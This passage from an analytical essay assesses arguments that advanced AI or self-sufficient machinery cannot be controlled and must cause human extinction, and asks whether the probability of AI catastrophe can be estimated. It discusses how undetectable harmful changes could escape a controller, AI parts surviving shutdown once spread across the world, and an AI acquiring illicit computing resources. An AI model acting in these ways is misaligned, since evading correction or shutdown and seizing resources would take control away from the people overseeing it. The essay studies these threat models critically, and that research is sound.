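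He argues that they will, because selection works on every physical effect that the parts have, while control works only on the few that the system can measure and influence. That difference is real, but the number of effects is a poor measure of how hard they are to control. A room contains about 10<sup>27</sup> molecules of air, yet a thermostat keeps it warm by measuring only the temperature. If safety means keeping temperature, oxygen and poisons within survivable ranges, a controller may not need to track the microscopic details.

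Petillo recognises that much depends on what kind of system the world is. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast can grow exponentially. He suggests that an AI managing the whole world might face a problem like the one with three bodies. But engineers steer spacecraft through a solar system with many more than three bodies by measuring each spacecraft's position and correcting errors as they appear. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but this is a serious problem for control only if corrections come too late.

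A longer version of the argument, posted in one of the forum debates, relies on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work. Its premise is that most algorithms are already in their simplest form, and its conclusion is that nobody can predict what they will do without running them in full. A commenter objected that anyone can add a useless line to a program without changing what it does, so many programs are longer than they need to be. The conclusion doesn't follow even for the shortest programs. The shortest program that prints a particular list of a million random digits has to be about as long as the list, but anyone can easily predict, without running it, that it will never print a letter.

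A simple model of selection shows how correction can work without being complete. Suppose the machinery has a trillion parts, and in each generation one in a billion undergoes a harmful change. Harmful parts leave 10% more copies than the others, but the controller finds and removes half of them every generation. Each generation then has 0.55 times as many harmful parts as the last, plus 1,000 new ones. Their number levels off at about 2,200, or one part in 450 million, and stays there. With a 10% copying advantage, the controller needs to remove only a little over 9% of harmful parts per generation to stop their number from growing without limit.

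The outcome is very different if the controller can never detect some of the harmful changes. If the number of undetectable parts grows by 10% each generation, one part will have a trillion descendants after about 290 generations. Ellen makes a similar point. Error correction removes the changes it can detect and leaves the rest to spread, so it selects for changes that escape detection, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

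This is the best support for the fifth premise, but it still requires a change that can spread through the machinery and make the planet deadly without anyone noticing in time. Effects usually become easier to detect as they grow, but a controller might detect the problem too late to reverse it, or might have lost the power to act. Ellen also argues that selection would work against the controller itself, because protecting people uses the machinery's resources and doesn't help it reproduce. That is a real danger if systems without a controller can compete with systems that have one. If a single system prevents rivals from arising, using resources to protect people doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

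### Could good engineering outpace selection?

One commenter argued that an AI could keep many copies of its software, have them repeatedly check one another, and switch off any copy that had changed. Checksums, short codes calculated from larger sets of data, make such checks very reliable. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a random change has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of going unnoticed. If a trillion machines each underwent a billion random changes a second for a billion years, the chance that even one change went unnoticed would be about 3 in 10<sup>40</sup>.

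Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits but doubts that it works at higher levels. A perfect copy of a program may still contain a virus, and a neural network with undamaged weights may give false answers. An automated economy could pollute the air while every computer in it worked as designed. The machinery also keeps learning, so there is no original to check its new code against.

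This reply is right about learned code, but designers could let most of the system learn while keeping its goals and safety limits fixed. Checksums could then protect the fixed parts from random changes. It is harder to ensure that fixed rules still detect harm after the rest of the system and the world around it have changed.

Another commenter pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that extra safeguards can stop small errors from building up. A defender of the argument replied that a Boeing aircraft had lost a door in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to closer control. That case shows that checks can miss something important, but not that failures must accumulate. The defender added that engineers normally learn more about a system over time, whereas a system that itself learns keeps producing new unknowns.

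Ellen's best reply is about incentives. A chip factory today depends on workers, and on a large part of the human economy for its materials, energy and machines. If it poisoned too many of these people, it would have to close or change its methods, even without a rule to prevent the harm. A fully automated factory could poison people and keep running. Deliberate control would then have to prevent the harm that mutual dependence limits now. This makes control harder but does not show that it is impossible.

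### Must the machines' needs be lethal?

The fourth premise gets much less attention, and Petillo calls it uncontroversial. Ellen's main example is temperature. Making chips involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and computers run best when very cold, but people need to stay near room temperature.

But a factory needs that heat only inside a furnace, and people already live near chip factories and data centres. Ellen also argues that hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, but a machine that works in almost any conditions has less need to change them. He concedes that machinery could control temperature and pressure locally, and says this makes the example misleading. He argues that the real problem is countless other conditions that nobody could track, but he doesn't identify them, so it is hard to judge whether they would be lethal.

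Selection also does little to favour machines that change the whole planet for their own benefit. Removing oxygen from the air might protect metal from corrosion, but it would protect every machine equally, including those that did none of the work. Machines that spent resources on it would leave fewer copies than machines that didn't. Selection can favour a local change that mainly helps the machines responsible, like the gas in the factory example, but that gas would have to kill people far beyond the factory to cause human extinction.

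Global harm is easier to explain as a by-product. A commenter gave the example of aerobic life, which is thought to have displaced most of the earlier organisms that could not tolerate oxygen, though the microbes that produced the oxygen had not planned this.

Growth in machines' energy use could also be enough on its own to end human life. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines used fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, and their energy use grew by 3% a year from the human level, it would match the absorbed sunlight in just under 300 years. The Earth would become too hot for people well before then. This argument doesn't depend on machines and people being made of different materials, so it would apply equally to a human economy that grew in the same way. The argument assumes that growth continues,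 so whether anything could stop it still matters.

### Space, symbiosis and restraint

Critics in the forum debates suggested several ways for people and machines to coexist. The simplest is for the machines to leave Earth and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population doesn't make decisions as a group, and the machines that stayed behind would save the resources the journey requires. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, Petillo links the objection's appeal to a picture of AGI as one very smart robot.

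Ellen's reply is a good reason not to expect every machine to leave voluntarily, but it doesn't rule out a system that keeps its factories on other planets and enforces a ban on building them on Earth. Whether the ban would last again depends on the fifth premise.

The same critic thought symbiosis was possible, because separate species have come to depend on each other before. Ellen answered that in those cases both partners were organic. Fully self-sufficient machinery would need nothing from people, so no exchange would keep the relationship going. That makes symbiosis less likely, but people could still survive without being useful, as many wild species do where humans have chosen to protect them.

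The critic's other main example was the restraint of Hindus in India, who have long regarded cows as sacred even though eating them would provide food. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolution, and that cows and people need nearly the same environment. Four thousand years is much longer than the 500 years that Landry allows for machinery to cause extinction, but generations may matter more than years. The Hindu tradition has lasted for about 160 human generations, whereas machine parts that reproduced every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years.

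Ellen also said that restraint would have to hold across nearly all the machinery, since a small part of it could keep growing and kill everyone. But a rule can work even when some break it, if others stop them. Most people don't commit murder, and the police can arrest some of those who do. The machines would need similar enforcement that acted before the damage became irreversible.

Other proposals would avoid the premises. One commenter suggested that an AI could move onto biological hardware. Ellen replied that it would then no longer be artificial in the relevant sense. In the discussion of Petillo's summary, someone who asked about bioengineered workers was told that the argument "would not apply, or only apply to a limited extent". So the argument is about hard, standardised machinery and doesn't cover every possible superintelligence.

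An AI that cared about people might also discover the problem and shut itself down. Petillo thinks this could work in a laboratory but might fail after the AI had spread across the world, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive. Landry's conclusion applies only if AGI continues to exist, so a successful shutdown would not contradict it.

### What a proof would need

In 2006 Yudkowsky described what an impossibility proof in this area would have to show. One possibility was that no AI could modify itself many times while keeping its total chance of failure knowably low. A proof of substrate-needs convergence would need at least three things that Landry and Ellen haven't yet provided in a form others can check.

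The argument would need a model of variation and selection that specifies how often parts change, how reliably they pass changes on, and how much each change affects the number of copies. The model would also have to connect success in copying with harm to people. If the most successful changes were harmless, such as better batteries, strong selection wouldn't imply extinction.

The proof also requires a limit on the controller's capacity. Ellen mentions one candidate, the law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are 1,000 possible disturbances and ten possible responses, and each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. At least one response must then cover 100 or more disturbances, so at least 100 outcomes remain possible, but people could survive all of them. The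 proof would have to show that the controller can't keep every outcome within the survivable range.

Finally, the argument would need a rate. Landry estimates that selection among the machines would cause extinction across ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives four reasons to expect this speed: machines would start with useful functions built in, code is quick to copy, hardware takes days or months to produce while a person takes decades, and the Earth is far from the conditions that would suit machinery. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than living things, but they don't yield a figure of 500 years. A proof that extinction is certain would have to show that the hazards add up to infinity, and without a rate, even such a proof could leave people millions of years.

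### The attempt to formalise it

In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), Ellen announced a project to put part of the argument into mathematics. He wrote that Landry had already formalised the reasoning with computer programs and "precise analytical language", but that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who works on the long-term future, joined as a collaborator. The two men needed about eight hours of conversation to arrive at a model Sandberg could work with.

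The model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit gives an unrelated result. Sandberg proposed representing both the AGI and its control system as functions that turn strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. The functions can vary in complexity and in "hashiness", or how much they mix information. The aim is to find out when a control system can still keep the AGI's output within a desired set.

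Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible actions and 100 of them are lethal. If the lethal ones are numbers 1 to 100, a controller can avoid them with one short rule. But if they are scattered without a pattern, the controller may need a list of all 100, and for a realistic number of actions no controller could store the list. The controller might still be able to use a short list of actions known to be safe, but this could leave the AI unable to run an economy. To apply a theorem about patternless functions to AGI, someone would also have to show that the effects of real actions on human survival have no pattern. Many ways of killing everyone, such as removing the oxygen, would involve changes that are easy to measure.

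Ellen expected a draft paper by April 2025 covering only the claim that AGI is uncontainable, and left the claim that extinction is certain for later work. In June 2025 Sandberg, Landry and Yampolskiy were due to meet at the University of Louisville, where Sandberg planned to ask about the known theoretical limits to control, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The programme, *Limits to Control Workshop*, listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. So far the project has produced a sketch of a model, conversation transcripts and plans for papers, but apparently no published theorem.

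One critic expected any eventual result to resemble Rice's theorem and to be only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. Ellen answered that the model was meant to rely on conservative assumptions. Nobody can settle the disagreement until the full assumptions are available.

The same critic objected to calling the existing reasoning a proof and said the burden was on its supporters to express it in a clear and standard way. Ellen replied that he had stopped using the word and now wrote "formal reasoning". He also said that software engineers and philosophers produce proofs without conventional mathematical notation. They do, but proofs in software verification follow explicit rules that a machine can check, which matters more than the notation. AI models can now write many such proofs, so the hardest part would probably be stating Landry's premises precisely.

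### Certain, likely or plausible?

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts about the argument, says that under the theory, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. In his own summary, Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, which is all the evidence supports. The critic who raised the example of sacred cows reached a similar view, and thought that claiming logical inevitability weakened a valuable warning about machines' physical needs.

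The argument doesn't show that extinction is likely, because nobody has estimated how often harmful changes would escape correction or how fast they would spread. It does identify circumstances that would increase the danger: many competing groups of machines, an economy that no longer needed people, and no authority able to stop the groups that did the most damage. A government could use that list without accepting that AGI must end in extinction.

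## Whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be determined

Landry's 500 years and Yampolskiy's 99.99% are forecasts about the whole world, and nobody could check them by testing one AI system. The chance of a worldwide catastrophe also depends on how many systems people build, who controls them and how governments react to the first serious accidents. Forecasters have no earlier cases from which to estimate that chance.

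In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, was 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

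That essay says a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases or by calculating from a trusted theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Forecasters have no similar cases of AI catastrophe to count and no trusted theory from which to calculate its probability.

Their track records on other questions don't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. According to the essay, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart reliably under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

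### When the record fits both models

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have this problem. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure from the available evidence. For example, the probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has ever seen one.

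The argument uses Bayes' rule. To compare two models of the world, we multiply the prior odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one model than under the other. Suppose a dangerous model gives a 60% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a safe model gives 1%. If one observer starts out 80% confident in the dangerous model and another starts out 10% confident, their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 48% and 7%.

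If the evidence were 100 times more probable under the safe model, the estimates would fall to about 3% and 1%, and the observers would nearly agree. But if both models predicted everything so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimates stay at 48% and 7%. The identifiability problem that arises for a single system then also arises for the world.

In the essay's version of Bayesian reasoning, the priors also depend on the language used to state the theories, because each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior weight and the number of bits varies by language. A language designed around misaligned goals might state the dangerous model in 10 fewer bits than the safe one, which would make the dangerous model's prior weight 1,024 times larger. Another language might do the reverse. The overall estimate would be 59.9% in the first language and 1.1% in the second.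 The essay takes its examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and from Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an asteroid.

A program of fixed length can translate theories from one language to the other, so the weights can differ only by a limited factor. The essay therefore doesn't conclude that any number is as good as another.

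Averaging over many moderate theories might give a more stable probability, but the essay argues that a change of language can reorder whole families of theories at once and so change the average. It proves what follows if this happens, but doesn't show that it happens with the frameworks people use.

The proof also assumes its main premise, that the likelihood ratio stays near 1, and shows that the priors then decide the answer. The essay claims that they would still decide it after a thousand years of safe AI. That is true only if the dangerous model places nearly all of the risk after those thousand years. A model with a 1% risk each year would give such a record only about a 1 in 23,000 chance, so it would lose nearly all its weight (leaving aside that only survivors can look at the record).

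Another part of the argument is that the same news can move people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe in opposite directions. Suppose an AI finds many previously unknown security flaws. One observer thinks AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. Another expects the shock to make governments act in time. Both started at 50%. If the first thinks the news is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and the second thinks it is half as likely, their estimates become 67% and 33%.

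The essay treats the gap between such observers as a random walk, in which each piece of news widens or narrows the gap by one step. If 40% of the news widens it, a gap of ten steps takes an average of 50 pieces of news to close. If 49% does, the average is 500. If more than half does, the gap may never close.

This disagreement differs from the one about priors, though. Observers who differ only in their priors agree on how well each model predicts the news, so the news multiplies their odds by the same factor. Their odds can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about what the models predict, which they can often debate and test.

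### Is AI like a first asteroid strike?

A commenter on the essay imagined intelligent aliens who see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for their planet, which has never had an impact. They can still work out what will happen from physics and geology. The commenter thought knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics bears on AI in the same way. People who argue about AI doom rely on models of how the world works, and others challenge those models with facts. An ideal reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom.

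The essay's author replied that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe. Even a lot of data isn't enough if the rival models all predict it. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence either, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner doesn't know the true laws of the universe and has to weigh every set that fits the data.

The reply's argument about the simulation is weak because Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't disagree about the physics of computers and brains. If they accept the same physical laws, they disagree about what those laws lead to, and enough computing could in principle narrow that disagreement. In practice nobody can run the simulation, so it can't be used to determine the probability of catastrophe today.

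The reply also assumes that the rival models agree about the present. Two models might give slightly different probabilities to many results, such as how often a training method produces deceptive behaviour. If a result has a 60% chance under one model and a 40% chance under the other, observing it gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of the first model. After 20 such results, if they are independent, the ratio is about 3,300. The author says a defender can combine parts of different models until both fit the record. But each such change usually makes a model longer, and under the essay's own rule a longer model starts with less weight.

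The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on a precursor, an event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way it would move their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Suppose the chance of this within ten years is 50% under the dangerous model and 2% under the safe model. The odds on the dangerous model then rise 25-fold if it happens and fall by about half if ten years pass without it. So the likelihood ratio doesn't have to stay near 1, provided people can find such events and agree on what they mean.

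### A loss that is permanent

The essay's second argument is about the common definition of an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, there is some date after which humanity never recovers, so whether a catastrophe has happened depends on the whole endless future.

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe by simulation would mean running many possible futures and having a program count the catastrophes. The program has to stop after reading a finite part of each future, so it will misjudge whether some losses are permanent. Suppose two futures share the same first million years of ruins, and the program stops there. If it reports a permanent loss, it is wrong about the future in which recovery begins the year after. If it reports no permanent loss, it is wrong about the future in which the ruins last forever.

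This is harder than the halting problem. Running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, but no finite run can confirm either a permanent loss or its absence. The essay proves that a more accurate classifier needs a longer description, containing information that no computation can supply. It concludes that people must choose between a simple definition that misjudges many futures and a complicated one that depends on their own framework.

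However, an event's probability can be known even when no finite run can show whether the event happens. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the event "from some point on, it never lands heads" has the same logical form as permanent loss. No finite series of tosses can confirm it or rule it out, but its probability is exactly zero. The chance of surviving forever in the earlier examples could also be calculated with simple arithmetic. The essay's argument is about models too complicated for such calculations, such as detailed simulations of society.

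Even then, the errors may have little effect on the estimate. If only 1% of the simulated futures change category after the program stops, the estimate changes by at most one percentage point. People can also choose an event with a deadline, such as the death of at least 90% of humanity before 2100. This excludes some outcomes people care about, but a finite simulation can determine whether the event happens.

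Greaves also considers defining existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value instead of a loss of potential. Analysts could then assess the loss at a particular date without waiting for the end of time. But they would need probabilities for what might happen afterwards, and people with different models would again disagree about those.

### Separating ignorance from chance

A single percentage doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. We know that one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

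An estimate of 25% for AI catastrophe can likewise reflect very different amounts of evidence. One expert might have strong evidence, 25% of it for catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have almost no evidence, split in the same proportion. In Lohn's calculation, the second expert's Belief in catastrophe is only 0.1%, while its Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both can't tell that the second is mainly reporting ignorance. Lohn's method doesn't reduce that ignorance, so policymakers still have to decide what to do about it.

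### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that researchers did produce a convincing argument that the risk was very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that its figure would be the probability of catastrophe only if the argument were sound. The total probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

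In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a million to the risk, and the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%.

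The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Counting serious flaws that don't lead to retraction would raise the rate.

They divide flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Proof-checking software can remove nearly all calculation mistakes but not the other two kinds of flaw, so a harm bound like Bengio's still depends on realizability.

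For example, before a collider at Brookhaven, New York, started up, physicists calculated that its chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival, and observers would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed.

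Max Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction after the collider had run for five years. Their new bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the risk is high, so the formula requires a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to find.

Very small probability estimates are especially sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Even if the argument for such a figure had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in that case, the total probability would be 10<sup>−18</sup>, which is 10<sup>22</sup> times higher.

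Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove this doubt completely, but an independent second argument can reduce it, as in Strigini's airliner example. A safety report on the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments about black holes the collider might create: they would evaporate; if they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge; and if they were stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

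The formula also applies to the paper itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that no experimental data existed on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, discussed the danger and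 concluded that they needed more experiments. The project tested the first bomb in July 1945 without those data.

The following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a classified report on the question. For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They lacked data on how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a higher rate than was likely, and found that the losses were still greater at every temperature they considered. The margin was smaller at very high temperatures, which only much larger bombs could produce, but they calculated that air heated by such bombs would lose extra energy to radiation, which would also stop the reaction. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

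In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the reactions. They found that nitrogen fused even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. This supported the safety argument, but the measurements came years after the test it concerned.

It is less clear how confident people should have been in 1945. Bethe told the science writer John Horgan in 1991 that he had been completely certain (Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints the interview). Bethe said Compton kept worrying because he hadn't seen the calculations. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating a chance of "slightly less" than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports instead that he would have stopped at three in a million. Bethe said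 that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all.

Bethe was right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but a similar calculation failed in 1954. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics and knew the stakes, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. A calculation about AI catastrophe would also have to model people and institutions, and nobody has equations for them as reliable as those for nuclear reactions.

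### Near-certainty in either direction

Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument raises a very low probability estimate but lowers a very high one. Suppose an argument concludes that catastrophe is certain, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed, the overall probability of catastrophe is 92%. For the overall probability to reach Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the chance of a flaw would have to be no more than 1 in 8,000. That would be a demanding standard even for a proof from agreed premises.

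Several arguments for catastrophe could support one another, as the black hole arguments did for safety, but only if they could fail separately. Yampolskiy's arguments about prediction, explanation and verification all assume that control requires something close to perfection, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong.

The claim that nobody can bound the risk is also hard to defend alongside the claim that catastrophe is certain. Both could be true, since certain catastrophe would make any ceiling below 100% false. But evidence that can't distinguish a safe future from a dangerous one can't show that the dangerous one is coming. Ellen makes both claims about self-sufficient machinery. His case for certain extinction relies on empirical premises, including that correction will fail and that machines' needs will be lethal. He can't defend those premises while also holding that nobody can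 learn enough about such machinery to estimate its effects.

Evidence might still establish a lower bound on the risk without establishing an upper bound. Someone can show that the risk is at least 10% by finding one route to catastrophe with that probability, but to show that it is at most 10%, they must account for every route. A claim that catastrophe is nearly certain also sets an upper bound, on the chance of avoiding it, so anyone who makes that claim must account for every way catastrophe could be avoided.

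None of this makes it reasonable to ignore the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", and says that people who set the risk aside must count the chance that they are wrong. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a rough limit on acceptable risk. Someone who is 95% sure that AI can't cause extinction, and would put the risk at 2% if it can, is accepting a risk of one in a thousand, 10,000 times that limit.
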